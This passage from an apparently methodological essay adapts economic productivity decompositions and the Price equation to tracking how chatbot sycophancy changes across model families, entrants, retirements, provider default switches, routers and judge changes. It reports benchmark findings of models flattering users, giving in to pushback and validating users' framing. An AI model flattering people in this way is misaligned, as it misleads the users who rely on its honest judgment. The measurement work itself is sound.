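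Baily, Hulten and Campbell (1992) were the first to split productivity growth in this way, for American manufacturing. With Σₛ for a sum over surviving families, Σₙ for new ones and Σₓ for retired ones, their formula is

Δz̄ = Σₛ q·Δz + Σₛ Δq·z′ + Σₙ q′·z′ − Σₓ q·z

The terms are within-lineage change, sorting among survivors (which economists call the "between" term), entry and exit. Because R is zero, the formula counts every new family as raising the average and every retired one as lowering it. Even a new chatbot that almost never flattered would have a positive entry term. Foster and colleagues point out that, as a result, the between term and the net effect of entry and exit would generally not be zero even if all factories were equally productive in both periods. If every family in the example flattered on 40% of prompts throughout, the formula would give +0.12 for entry, −0.08 for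 exit and −0.04 for sorting.

The flaw is smaller if an analyst looks only at the combined effect of entry and exit. R then affects the result only through the difference between the newcomers' share and the retired families' share, so it has no effect if the two shares are equal. Baily and his co-authors concluded that entry and exit play only a very small role in industry growth over five-year periods.

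Foster and colleagues removed the flaw by setting R to the old average, z̄. Their formula, which the literature abbreviates to FHK, is

Δz̄ = Σₛ q·Δz + Σₛ Δq·(z − z̄) + Σₛ Δq·Δz + Σₙ q′·(z′ − z̄) − Σₓ q·(z − z̄)

FHK report the interaction separately as the middle term, which they call the "cross" term. In the example, the five terms are −0.040 (within), −0.008 (sorting), +0.005 (cross), +0.039 (entry) and +0.034 (exit). They are a finer breakdown of the three-term Price equation. The sorting and exit terms add up to the Price equation's +0.026, and the within and cross terms add up to its −0.035. D's entry term of +0.039 is the same in both because both compare D with the old average.

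Griliches and Regev had taken a different reference level in a 1995 study of Israeli industry. Their formula (GR) uses midpoints throughout. If a hat marks the midpoint of an old and a new value, and m is the midpoint of the old and new averages, then

Δz̄ = Σₛ q̂·Δz + Σₛ Δq·(ẑ − m) + Σₙ q′·(z′ − m) − Σₓ q·(z − m)

In the example, m is 0.385 and the terms are −0.0375, −0.004, +0.0345 and +0.037. As with the earlier midpoint weights, there is no separate interaction term.

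Foster and colleagues prefer their own formula, FHK, because GR's midpoint shares make the within term partly reflect where customers went. They concede that GR is less affected by random errors in the data. If a factory overstates its hours one year, its share of all hours looks too high and its output per hour too low. These false changes go in opposite directions, which makes the FHK cross term negative and inflates the within term. An AI company that counted some requests twice would have the same problem if it used those counts for both usage shares and the number of flattering replies per request. Measuring the flattery rate with separate test prompts avoids this, because errors in the usage log then don't affect the rate.

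### Olley and Pakes, with and without entry

Olley and Pakes took another approach in a 1996 study of the telecommunications equipment industry. Instead of following firms over time, they split the average within each year:

z̄ = u + Σ (q − 1/k)·(z − u)

Here k is the number of families and u is their unweighted average. The sum after it, which economists loosely call a covariance, is positive if the more popular families flatter more. Comparing two years shows how much of the change came from u and how much from the covariance.

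In the example, the plain average rises from 0.333 to 0.400 and the covariance falls from +0.037 to zero. Both surviving families improve, and the average rises only because D replaces C. An analyst who saw only the average and the covariance might wrongly think that developers had made their models more flattering. The formula has no entry or exit term, so it has no reference level for entrants. Its advantage, as Foster and colleagues note, is that it doesn't depend on accurate measurement of entry and exit. An analyst could use it without deciding which of this year's models descends from which of last year's.

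Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, added the missing terms. Their formula (DOPD) begins by treating the survivors, the newcomers and the retired as three groups, each with its own usage-weighted mean:

Δz̄ = (z̄ₛ′ − z̄ₛ) + qₙ′·(z̄ₙ′ − z̄ₛ′) + qₓ·(z̄ₛ − z̄ₓ)

The method compares new models with the surviving models' mean in the final period, and retired models with the survivors' mean in the initial period. The survivors, A and B, together flattered on 41.25% of prompts in the initial period and 35.7% in the final period, so their term is −0.055. Entry contributes 0.30 × (0.50 − 0.357) = +0.043, and exit contributes 0.20 × (0.4125 − 0.20) = +0.043 after rounding.

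A second step applies the Olley-Pakes split to the survivors alone, using each model's share of the survivors' total use. Their plain average fell from 0.40 to 0.35 and their covariance fell from 0.0125 to 0.0071, so most of the −0.055 change comes from the drop in the plain average.

| Formula | Reference level for D | Survivors | Entry | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baily and colleagues | zero | −0.080 | +0.150 | −0.040 |
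| FHK | old average, 0.37 | −0.043 | +0.039 | +0.034 |
| GR | midpoint of old and new averages, 0.385 | −0.042 | +0.035 | +0.037 |
| DOPD | survivors' new average, 0.357 | −0.055 | +0.043 | +0.043 |

Every row adds up to +0.03, apart from rounding. All the methods except the original formula give the same signs, and their results differ by little more than a percentage point.

DOPD has the clearest interpretation. The survivors' term is how much the average would have changed without entry or exit. The entry term is the difference D makes to the final average, which is 0.40 with D and 0.357 without it. The second figure assumes that, without D, its users would have split between A and B in proportion to those families' existing use. Former users of C might well have preferred the less flattering A, in which case the average without D would have been below 0.357.

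Melitz and Polanec argue that any formula with a single reference level is biased, and they show why with an economy where all firms are equally productive and grow at the same rate. For chatbots, suppose every family flatters on 40% of prompts one year and 30% the next. C again has 20% of use and disappears, and D arrives and gets 30%. Both behave exactly like their rivals, so neither C's exit nor D's entry changes the average, and DOPD gives zero for each. FHK gives −0.03 for entry because D flatters less than chatbots did the year before, and GR gives −0.015 for entry and −0.01 for exit. Both formulas attribute part of the general improvement to turnover.

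Whether this is a bias depends on the question. Comparing D with the old average, as FHK does, is the right way to find out whether the new chatbots are less flattering than the ones people used a year ago. FHK's entry term is misleading only if it is read as the effect of letting D into the market.

### The Slovenian test

Melitz and Polanec tried the three formulas on Slovenian manufacturing from 1995 to 2000, when the country was recovering from the shock of its economic reforms. Their data covered the whole sector: 2,677 firms that survived the five years, 1,903 that entered and 1,191 that left. They measured labour productivity as the logarithm of value added per worker and used employment shares as weights. It rose by 50.3 log points. (A log point is a hundredth of a unit on the natural logarithm scale, or roughly 1% for small changes.)

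| Contribution, in log points | FHK | GR | DOPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving firms | 34.5 | 34.7 | 44.9 |
| Entry | +9.9 | +4.1 | −2.3 |
| Exit | +6.0 | +11.6 | +7.7 |
| Reallocation as a share of survivors' growth | 12% | 11% | 27% |

New firms account for a fifth of the growth under FHK, but their contribution is negative under DOPD. They were less productive than the surviving firms in 2000, so they lowered that year's average. But the survivors had improved so much since 1995 that the new firms were still well above the 1995 average. FHK compares new firms with the 1995 average and GR compares them with the midpoint of the 1995 and 2000 averages, which is why FHK's figure is the highest and GR's is in the middle. GR's exit term is large because it compares the firms that closed with the same midpoint, which the economy had not yet reached when they were open.

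The disagreement grew over time. From 1995 to 1996, all three formulas gave a contribution from entry of between −2 and −3 points. FHK's figure then rose every year, while DOPD's stayed between −2 and −3.2. Entrants' position relative to survivors had changed little, but the 1995 benchmark was increasingly out of date.

Melitz and Polanec do not explain why the group averages they give as the basis for these results imply a total rise of about 72 log points rather than 50. Entrants are below survivors at every horizon in those averages too, so the DOPD entry term has the same sign whichever figures are right.

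The last row of the table depends on a separate choice about how to measure reallocation among survivors. Under DOPD, this reallocation added 12 points to productivity, about three times as much as under the other two formulas. Part of the gap arises because DOPD attributes more growth to survivors overall. The rest arises because DOPD measures reallocation with the Olley-Pakes covariance, and Melitz and Polanec say that theory does not predict whether this should give a higher or lower figure. With total factor productivity, which relates output to capital as well as labour, the reallocation term was −7% of survivors' growth under FHK and +23% under DOPD.

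The results also depend on whether the measure is converted to logarithms. When Melitz and Polanec repeated the DOPD calculation for labour productivity without logarithms, reallocation rose from 27% to 36% of the survivors' contribution. A flattery rate is better left unconverted, because on a logarithmic scale a fall from 2% to 1% counts as much as a fall from 60% to 30%, and the weighted mean of the logarithms no longer gives the share of replies that flatter.

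### The trouble with the plain average

The second step of DOPD is poorly suited to chatbots because the plain average gives a little-used model the same weight as a dominant one. Suppose only two model families survive a period. The large one has 99% of use and flatters on 40% of prompts throughout. The small one has 1% of use, and its developer cuts its flattery rate from 60% to 20%. No users switch between them.

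The usage-weighted mean falls by 0.4 percentage points, from 40.2% to 39.8%. DOPD splits this into a fall of 20 points in the plain average and a rise of 19.6 points in the covariance. Both numbers are correct as defined, but an analyst who read the first as the effect of revisions and the second as the effect of usage shifts would report two large, opposite effects in a market where almost nobody noticed a change. The covariance term differs from the Price equation's sorting term, which would be zero here.

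Melitz and Polanec value the Olley-Pakes split because theories of how markets allocate customers make predictions about both of its parts, one of which is the plain average. The plain average of flattery could describe what developers offer, as opposed to what people use, but it would still depend on which models are included. Ten experimental models with hardly any users could change it as much as ten popular assistants.

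### Choosing a formula for a market with fast turnover

The first step of DOPD does not require the second. An analyst can separate survivors, entry and exit as Melitz and Polanec do, then split the survivors' term with the midpoint weights from the previous section. If r is a family's share of the survivors' total use, and hats again mark midpoints, the formula is

Δz̄ = Σₛ Δr·ẑ + Σₛ r̂·Δz + qₙ′·(z̄ₙ′ − z̄ₛ′) + qₓ·(z̄ₛ − z̄ₓ)

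For the market with D, this gives −0.005 for sorting among survivors, −0.050 for revisions, +0.043 for entry and +0.043 for exit. For the market with the tiny family, it gives zero for sorting and −0.4 percentage points for revisions, which is what happened. This method seems the best choice for chatbots because it keeps a benchmark from the right period for newcomers and weights each revision by how many people encounter it.

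The formula does need survivors. If A and B had disappeared along with C, there would be nothing to compare D with, and the formula would be undefined. FHK would still produce numbers, attributing the whole change to entry, and GR would attribute half to entry and half to exit. Neither answer means much, because no data could separate entry from exit when every model is replaced. A benchmark based on a few survivors with 5% of all use is hardly better, because a revision to one of them could change the sign of the entry term.

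The remedy is to measure change over shorter intervals. Foster and colleagues report that American factories that closed within a year had accounted for 2% of manufacturing employment at the start of that year, and factories that opened during it accounted for 1% at its end. Over ten years, the figures were 28% and 26%. Chatbot families that last only a year or two need monthly or quarterly comparisons. The choice of formula also matters less over such short intervals, as it did in Slovenia's first year.

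However, short intervals change what counts as entry. Suppose D had 3% of all use at the end of its first month and grew to 30% over the following year, while A and B kept their final flattery rates and their sizes relative to each other. In a monthly analysis, D's entry term would be only 0.03 × 0.143 = +0.004. The other +0.039 would appear in later months as sorting, because D would by then count as a survivor. An annual comparison would count the whole +0.043 as entry. Both analyses are correct, but the monthly one could leave readers thinking that new models hardly matter.

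An analyst can prevent this by keeping a separate line for all families launched within the past year and adding up their monthly contributions, whether these count as entry, sorting or revision in the formula. The analyst should not assume that a new family keeps behaving as it did at launch. Foster and colleagues note that young factories are on average less productive than old ones, partly because the weak ones close early and partly because the others improve with experience. A developer may likewise revise a new chatbot heavily in its first few months.

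Publishing the FHK entry term next to the DOPD one is also useful. When the two have opposite signs, as in Slovenia, the newcomers' average falls between the old average and the survivors' new one. For flattery, this could mean that new chatbots flatter less than people were used to but more than the established families do now, and a regulator would want to know both facts.

No formula can correct a mistake about which families are new. If D is C's successor under another name, as the next section considers, the market had no entry or exit. The same problem occurs in factory statistics, where a broken link between two years' records for the same factory looks like one closure and one opening. Foster and colleagues mention that estimates of entry and exit in American manufacturing were somewhat lower after the census improved those links.

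## Deciding what counts as one model family

The calculation for the market with the newcomer D treated C as retired and D as new. Suppose instead that D is C's next release under a new name. That lineage then grows from 20% to 30% of all use, and its flattery rate rises from 20% to 50%. There is no entry or exit, so the standard Price equation applies:

Sorting: −0.10 × 0.45 + 0.10 × 0.20 = −0.025

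Within-lineage: 0.30 × (−0.05) + 0.40 × (−0.05) + 0.30 × 0.30 = +0.055

From the same data, an analyst who treats D as new would report that developers made their existing models less flattering, while one who treats D as C's successor would report that revisions made models more flattering. A third analyst might learn that D comes from B's developer and count each developer as one lineage. The share of use held by B's developer then rises from 50% to 70%, and the average flattery rate of its models falls from 45% to 44.3%.

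| How the analyst classifies D | Sorting | Within-lineage | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| New family | +0.026 | −0.035 | +0.039 |
| C's successor | −0.025 | +0.055 | none |
| Second model from B's developer | +0.050 | −0.020 | none |

C's retirement counts as sorting in the first and last rows. The conflict remains under other weights. If D is treated as C's successor, the within-lineage term is still positive with midpoint weights (+0.0375) and with initial shares (+0.020). The sorting term is less stable and becomes +0.010 at the final flattery rates.

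### Five candidate units

An analyst could group models by developer, product, named family, size tier or dated version. Each grouping reveals some shifts in usage but counts others as changes within a group. The examples here come from OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT and also sells access to its models through an application programming interface (API) that other companies' software can call.

| Unit | Example | Usage shifts it shows | Usage shifts it hides |
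|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI | Between companies | Between one company's models |
| Product | ChatGPT | Between apps or services | Between models inside one app |
| Named family | GPT-5 | Between generations | Between sizes in one generation |
| Size tier | OpenAI's "mini" models | Between large and small models | Between successive models of one size |
| Dated version | GPT-5.3 Instant after its update of 16 March 2026 | Every move to different weights or settings | None |

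Researchers need to group models by developer to compare companies, and by product to study what happens to people who keep using the same app. The two groupings don't nest neatly, because one model can serve several products. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, GPT-4o left ChatGPT in February 2026 but stayed in the API. It therefore counts as removed in a study of ChatGPT but as still available in a study of the API.

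Dated versions are the most precise unit, but they accumulate quickly. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list three changes to how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasons before it answers, all between 10 January and 4 February 2026. One corrected an accidental reduction. Each change of settings made a new version, so the model had four versions in less than a month.

Any larger unit requires a rule for deciding which model succeeds which. Names are a poor guide. For instance, OpenAI describes ChatGPT's voice mode as using a base model similar to GPT-4o, but a different model from the GPT-4o that answered in text. Developers sometimes publish which model succeeds which. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) names gpt-5-main, the fast model, as the successor to GPT-4o, and gpt-5-thinking, the slower reasoning model, as the successor to o3. It lists four more pairs for other sizes, but no successor for GPT-4.5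 or the full-sized GPT-4.1, both of which GPT-5 replaced in ChatGPT.

Another clue that two models belong to the same family is that the developer moves old conversations from one to the other. When OpenAI retired the GPT-5.1 models in March 2026, chats with GPT-5.1 Instant continued on GPT-5.3 Instant, while chats with GPT-5.1 Thinking continued on GPT-5.4 Thinking. A third criterion would be whether one model's weights descend from the other's, but outsiders usually cannot trace this for closed models.

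The developer's published list seems the best starting point, as long as the analyst adopts it before seeing the trait scores. However, a developer could keep a very flattering new model out of its within-lineage term by presenting the model as a separate product. Where the link is doubtful, as with C and D, the analyst should publish the results under both definitions.

### The nested calculation

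Much of the conflict disappears if the analyst reports several levels at once. The formula for models within families, from the section on the Price equation, also works with developers at the top, their named models below them, and updates to each model at the bottom:

Δz̄ = Σ Δq·z + Σ q′·(Σ Δs·y) + Σ q′·(Σ s′·Δy)

Here q is a developer's share of all use, z is the developer's average flattery rate, s is a model's share of its developer's use, and y is the model's flattery rate. The three terms measure, in order, shifts in use between developers, shifts in use between one developer's models, and revisions, meaning updates to a model that keeps its name.

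Suppose C and D come from the same developer and D has flattered on 50% of prompts since its launch. Sorting between developers still contributes −0.025. The developer's switch from C to D contributes 0.30 × (0.50 − 0.20) = +0.090, and the revisions of A and B contribute −0.035. The puzzling within-lineage term of +0.055 was the sum of these last two contributions.

D had no users in the first period, so its score at launch stands in for the missing initial rate. This works because a version with fixed weights and settings should score the same on the same prompts whenever someone tests it. The move from C to D then counts as sorting between models, and any later update to D counts as revision.

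In a second example, usage shifts at all three levels. Developer F offers an old model, F1, and a newer one, F2. Its rival G has only one model.

| Model | Share of all use, before → after | Flattery rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.45 → 0.12 | 0.50 → 0.50 |
| F2 | 0.05 → 0.48 | 0.30 → 0.25 |
| G | 0.50 → 0.40 | 0.20 → 0.20 |
| Total or mean | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.34 → 0.26 |

F's share of all use grows from 50% to 60%. Its average flattery rate was 48% at the start, well above G's, so sorting between developers contributes +0.028. F2's share of F's use grows from 10% to 80%, which contributes 0.60 × 0.70 × (0.30 − 0.50) = −0.084. The update to F2 contributes 0.60 × 0.80 × (−0.05) = −0.024.

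Readers can regroup these terms to fit their own definition. With developers as lineages, sorting is +0.028 and within-lineage change is −0.108. With named models as lineages, sorting is +0.028 − 0.084 = −0.056 and within-lineage change is −0.024. Usage moved toward flattery under the first definition and away from it under the second, because it shifted to the more flattering developer but, within that developer, to the less flattering model.

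### When the provider moves the users

The figures for F do not show whether users or the provider caused the shift from F1 to F2. Users may have picked F2 from a menu, or the provider may have made it the default. Providers often move large numbers of users at once.

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI began making GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) lists GPT-4o, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 as the models that GPT-5 replaced for signed-in users. The programmer Willison (2025) noted that the old models disappeared from a consumer account as soon as it received GPT-5. After complaints, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to restore GPT-4o for Plus subscribers and to watch usage when deciding how long to keep it. By 12 August, GPT-4o was back in the menu for all paying users but not free ones.

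On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, along with the original GPT-5 models. It said that some paying users had wanted more time to adapt and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style, and that this feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It also reported "only 0.1% of users still choosing GPT‑4o each day".

That figure is hard to turn into a usage share because it counts people, and a few devoted users may send many messages. It is also unclear from the announcement whether the total includes free users, who could not choose GPT-4o. If it does, and if one user in twenty paid (a hypothetical figure), 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. Most people had also received a different default for months. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how many would have stayed with GPT-4o if OpenAI had left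 it in place.

The original switch reduced sycophancy. On prompts chosen because they could draw out a bad response, OpenAI gave GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 0.145, gpt-5-main 0.052 and gpt-5-thinking 0.040. In early trials on live traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. If all of GPT-4o's use had moved to gpt-5-main, the average score for that use would have fallen by 0.093. That whole fall would count as within-lineage change if lineages follow OpenAI's list of successors, but as sorting if each named model is its own lineage, even though hardly anyone had chosen to move.

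Later switches gave some users more choice. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported that paying users could keep GPT-5.3 Instant for three months after GPT-5.5 Instant became the default in May 2026. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* explains that company and university workspaces move to the newest models automatically but can turn on access to some older ones for a limited time, a choice that may be up to an administrator.

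People can also switch models by changing price plans. According to the October 2026 update in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the Chat tab uses GPT-6 Luna for the Free and Go plans and GPT-6 Sol for more expensive ones. Someone who upgrades from Free to Plus for a higher usage limit therefore switches models too, perhaps without knowing it.

### Routers

The router introduced with GPT-5 sends each message to the fast model or the reasoning model, depending on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needs and any explicit request to think hard. When users reach their limit, a mini version takes over. OpenAI trained the router partly on records of when users switched models and which responses they preferred, so users' past choices influence where it sends later messages.

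The router increased free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% in four months, according to *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025). In December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatic switching for the Free and Go plans and made GPT-5.2 Instant their default. The same article attributes the change to a fall in daily active users, who preferred quick answers, while Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* points to the cost of the larger models.

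The router probably had very little effect on average sycophancy. Even if the rise to 7% referred to messages, moving 6% of messages from a model that scores 0.052 to one that scores 0.040 would lower the mean by only 0.0007. The effect would be larger for a trait on which the two models differ more.

Routing by subject can matter even when overall usage shares barely change. In 2025, OpenAI sent the parts of conversations that showed acute distress to reasoning models. On 3 October it updated GPT-5 Instant to handle such messages equally well and began routing them to that model instead. This may have affected few messages, and it would hardly change an average over all use, but people in distress were now getting replies from a different model.

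An analyst who studies ChatGPT's automatic mode should treat the router and its models as one unit, test them together, and count a change to the router as a revision, because users of that mode choose the system and not its parts. If the provider publishes how many messages each model handles, the nested calculation can split the system's change into the part due to routing and the part due to changes in the models.

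### A separate line for provider-made moves

Whether to count a default switch as sorting depends on the purpose of the classification. Vrba and Gould define sorting as any change in representation, whatever its cause, so a default switch qualifies. But that label would mislead readers who want to separate users' decisions from developers' decisions, and a new default looks like a revision to someone who opens the same app every day.

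Changing the default model also differs somewhat from revising a model, because the old model may still be available. In August 2025, paying users returned to GPT-4o after OpenAI had replaced it as the default, which they could not have done if OpenAI had retrained the only model on offer. Users who stay with a new default may like it or may never have noticed the change.

The best solution is to report provider-made moves on their own line. That line should include every move made without the user selecting a different model, whether through a new default, a retirement or a router. In the example with F, 70 percentage points of use moved from F1 to F2. Suppose 60 of them moved when F changed the default, and the other ten moved because users chose F2. Only the 60 points would go on the separate line.

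| Source of change | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Users move between developers | +0.028 |
| Users choose F2 over F1 | −0.012 |
| F makes F2 the default | −0.072 |
| F updates F2 | −0.024 |
| Total | −0.080 |

Users' own moves add up to +0.016, a slight shift toward flattery, and F's decisions add up to −0.096. An analyst who counted the default switch as sorting would report a sorting term of −0.056 and could easily conclude that users had turned away from flattering models.

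The provider can fill in this line if its logs record whether each user selected a model or received it automatically. Outsiders can only approximate it, for example by attributing a sudden jump in usage shares on the day of a switch to the provider. This works badly when the rollout is gradual or a popular new model is released on the same day.

### Where a new model's users come from

Users also move between versions by choice, and Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025) provides some evidence on where they go. He tracked daily use of 249 models from January to April 2025 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to many companies' models, and compared the use of leading models before and after three releases. OpenRouter covers only part of the market.

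Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February. As its use rose, use of the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet clearly fell, while DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B showed no obvious change. Fradkin suggests that people willing to pay for the best coding model may already have been using the older Sonnet, or that some may be loyal to the brand. Almost all of this movement is within-lineage change if Sonnet counts as one lineage, but it is sorting between lineages if each version counts separately. Under either definition, sorting between developers is close to zero.

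Google's releases had a different effect. Gemini 2.0 Flash was soon used more than any model Fradkin compared it with, but use of those models, including the older Gemini 1.5 Flash, did not fall at the same time. Use of Gemini 2.5 Pro also grew without an obvious drop in use of other models, although the version he studied was free and had usage limits. He concludes that these releases expanded the market.

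A model in a growing market can lose share without losing users. Total use of OpenRouter rose from about 50 billion tokens a day to more than 250 billion during the study, so a model that stayed at 10 billion tokens a day would have fallen from about 20% of use to less than 4%.

Fradkin's method assumes that nothing else important happened around each release and that the release itself did not draw people to or from OpenRouter. The second assumption is doubtful for the Gemini models if they expanded the market. His data also do not follow individuals, so the evidence that users moved from the old Sonnet to the new one is that their usage curves crossed at the expected time. Companies rather than users may have caused some of the movement, since the maker of a coding app can change the default model for everyone who uses it.

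Using such patterns to define a successor, so that a new model succeeds whichever one its users came from, would be circular. The sorting term would shrink toward zero for the same reason it does when the analyst links the two periods by user. Under this rule, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would count as a successor, but Gemini 2.0 Flash would not, despite its name.

### Branching and merging families

Models whose weights are public are also hard to sort into families, because anyone can modify them and one model can have hundreds of direct descendants. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them, and used the site's records to draw family trees. The tree that starts with IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, contains 147 models over five generations.

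They then measured how similar related models were, mainly by comparing the terms in their metadata, which includes each model's licence, languages and task. For this they used only fine-tuned models, which are existing models that someone has trained further. Models in the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did, but two models with the same parent were more alike than a parent and its child.

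If changes were random, two siblings would differ more from each other than from their parent, because both sets of changes would separate them. For siblings to be more alike than parent and child, their changes must go in similar directions. Laufer and colleagues conclude that change between generations is fast and directed. Licences differed in 15% of parent–child pairs, usually because the child had a more permissive one, and the listed task differed in 23%. Descendants also tended to list fewer languages, often only English.

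The researchers compared metadata and model cards (the documents that accompany models) rather than the models' behaviour. A model whose card lists only English may still answer in French. Siblings could also look alike partly because of how their records are produced. Both carry a tag that names their parent, which the parent lacks, and about 30% of derivative models have cards that mention automatic generation.

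If behaviour changes in the same way, an analyst could not test a popular base model and assume that its descendants share its score. The within-lineage term of the decomposition could also be large, even in a market with many small families, because random changes tend to cancel out in an average but changes in the same direction do not.

Branching is easy to handle because a lineage's final share includes the use of all its descendants, and its final trait is the usage-weighted mean of theirs. The analyst must still decide where each family begins. Laufer and colleagues treat Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B, two sizes of one release from the Chinese company Alibaba, as separate families because each is its own base model. Most users would probably call them one family.

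Merged models are harder to assign to one family because they have several parents. Developers make them by combining the weights of existing models, often by averaging. Laufer and colleagues left merges out of their comparison of relatives, noting that merges were much rarer than other kinds of derivative. In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, Gilestro (2026) found that merges of three specialised language models scored higher overall than any of the three. A merged model's traits are therefore not necessarily the average of its parents' traits.

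Kerr and Godfrey-Smith's equation allows a descendant to have several ancestors, but the analyst must choose how much of the descendant's use to assign to each. Suppose a merged model has 10% of all use and flatters on 50% of prompts, while its parents flattered on 20% and 60%. Assigning all its use to the first parent adds +0.03 to the within-lineage term, assigning it all to the second adds −0.01, and splitting it equally adds +0.01. An equal split is a reasonable default if the developer averaged the parents equally. Switching rules changes the sorting term by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the analyst should state which rule applies.

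Closed models can have mixed ancestry too. OpenAI describes GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, as its first model to combine the training methods of its Codex coding models with those of GPT-5. A month later, it built that model's coding abilities into GPT-5.4. An analyst who treated Codex and GPT-5 as separate lineages would have to decide which one GPT-5.4 continues, or split GPT-5.4's usage between them.

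## Measuring the same trait in every model

Once the families are settled, the analyst needs a flattery rate for each of them in both periods to use the formulas. Analysts usually measure this rate by sending a model a set of prompts and having a second AI model, the judge, label the answers. Rates are comparable only if everything except the model stays the same, so the analyst needs one fixed set of prompts, one scoring method, and a round of testing in each period that covers every family.

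Measuring the same trait in every model takes planning because developers retire models. For instance, nobody can now test GPT-4o as it behaved in ChatGPT. A general name may point to a different model next month, so the analyst should test dated versions where a developer offers them, and finish before their retirement date. The analyst should keep the full answers as well as the scores, so that a better judge can score the answers again, or score them for another trait, after the model is retired.

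### Several behaviours under one name

"Sycophancy" covers several behaviours, and a model can rank high on one and low on another. The benchmark SycEval mainly tests whether a model gives in to a user's factual claims. Another benchmark, ELEPHANT, tests whether a model protects the user's self-image when criticism would be justified. Klem and Peters (2026) note in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* that the two benchmarks ranked the same models in opposite orders. Gemini was the most sycophantic on SycEval and the least on ELEPHANT.

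Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found a similar conflict within a single test. They gave eleven models 240 short moral stories, pushed back on each verdict, and measured how much more often the models reversed their verdicts than when asked again without pushback. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, reversals rose by 38.1 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and 13.1 for Claude Haiku 4.5. When the user only cautiously questioned the answer, they rose by 4.7 and 21.7 points, respectively. Across ten of the models, rankings based on the two styles of pushback had an average correlation of −0.01.

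If users left Haiku for GPT-5-mini, the sorting term would therefore be positive for one style of pushback and negative for the other. Both results would be correct, so the analyst has to name the exact behaviour. The analyst also has to use one answer format throughout. Huang and Zhang tried free replies, yes/no questions and multiple choice, and the rankings for the questioning style correlated at only 0.30 to 0.63 between formats.

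### Testing the product people use

Researchers mostly test models through APIs, while most of the public uses apps and websites. A review that Klem and Peters cite found that 96% of 113 sycophancy studies relied mainly on APIs. Klem and Peters compared the two routes for four models, using posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They collected 57,000 responses and measured four behaviours: validating the user, softening criticism, accepting the user's framing, and "moral sycophancy" (telling each side of a conflict that it is not at fault). A dated snapshot of GPT-4o judged the first three. Moral sycophancy needed no judge because the models had to answer with a fixed label.

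| Model | Sycophantic in the consumer interface | Sycophantic through the API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |

These rates pool the four behaviours. Three of the models were more sycophantic in the interface than through the API, but DeepSeek was less sycophantic in the interface, mainly because its moral sycophancy was 43.0% there and 82.3% through the API. Consumer products add system prompts, routing and safety filters, but the experiment could not show which of these caused the differences.

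The choice of route can change the sign of the sorting term. If a tenth of all use moves from ChatGPT to DeepSeek, the term is 0.10 × (68.3 − 63.6) = +0.5 percentage points with the API scores and 0.10 × (60.5 − 81.6) = −2.1 points with the interface scores. An analyst who has usage figures for consumer apps therefore needs scores from those apps. These scores take more work to collect because outsiders cannot control an app's sampling settings. Klem and Peters sent every prompt three times in fresh conversations, and the three answers received the same label in 75.8% of the judged cases. They have released their software for automating these tests.

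### When the judge changes

A new judge can make an unchanged model look revised. In the three-family market from the section on the Price equation, average flattery fell from 42% to 37%, with a sorting term of +0.04 and a within-lineage term of −0.09. Suppose a new version of the judge scores the second period and labels six percentage points more of every family's replies as flattering. The final mean is then 43%, and the analyst reports that flattery rose by one percentage point.

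The sorting term is still +0.04 because it uses only the initial rates. Even if it used the final rates, an equal error in every family would cancel out, since the changes in share add up to zero. The whole error goes into the within-lineage term, which becomes −0.03.

The remedy is to give the new judge the stored answers from the first period. Their text has not changed, so any change in their scores comes from the judge. If z* is a family's score when the new judge rates its old answers, then

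z′ − z = (z* − z) + (z′ − z*)

The first bracket is the effect of changing the judge, and the second is the change in the model. In the example, the new judge gives the old answers an average of 48%. The true five-point fall now shows as the difference between 48% and 43%, and the judge's effect of +6 points can be reported separately.

Errors this large are realistic. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models grade 2,377 student essays and compared five pairs of older and newer versions. All five version changes shifted the average grade, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Someone who switched versions in the pair with the largest shift halfway through a school year would have seen a large decline in writing that never happened. Correlation with human grades gives little sign of such a shift, because it ignores how high or low a judge's grades are overall.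 The twelve judges' correlations all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, yet their average grades differed by as much as 219 points. A measure of agreement that counts such differences moved along with the average grade in four of the five version changes.

Sunkavalli recommends rescoring a fixed set of essays on a schedule. A set of 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts, but detecting the smallest would have taken about 100. One judge, Claude Sonnet 4, became unavailable during the study, so an analyst cannot count on still having the old judge to score new answers.

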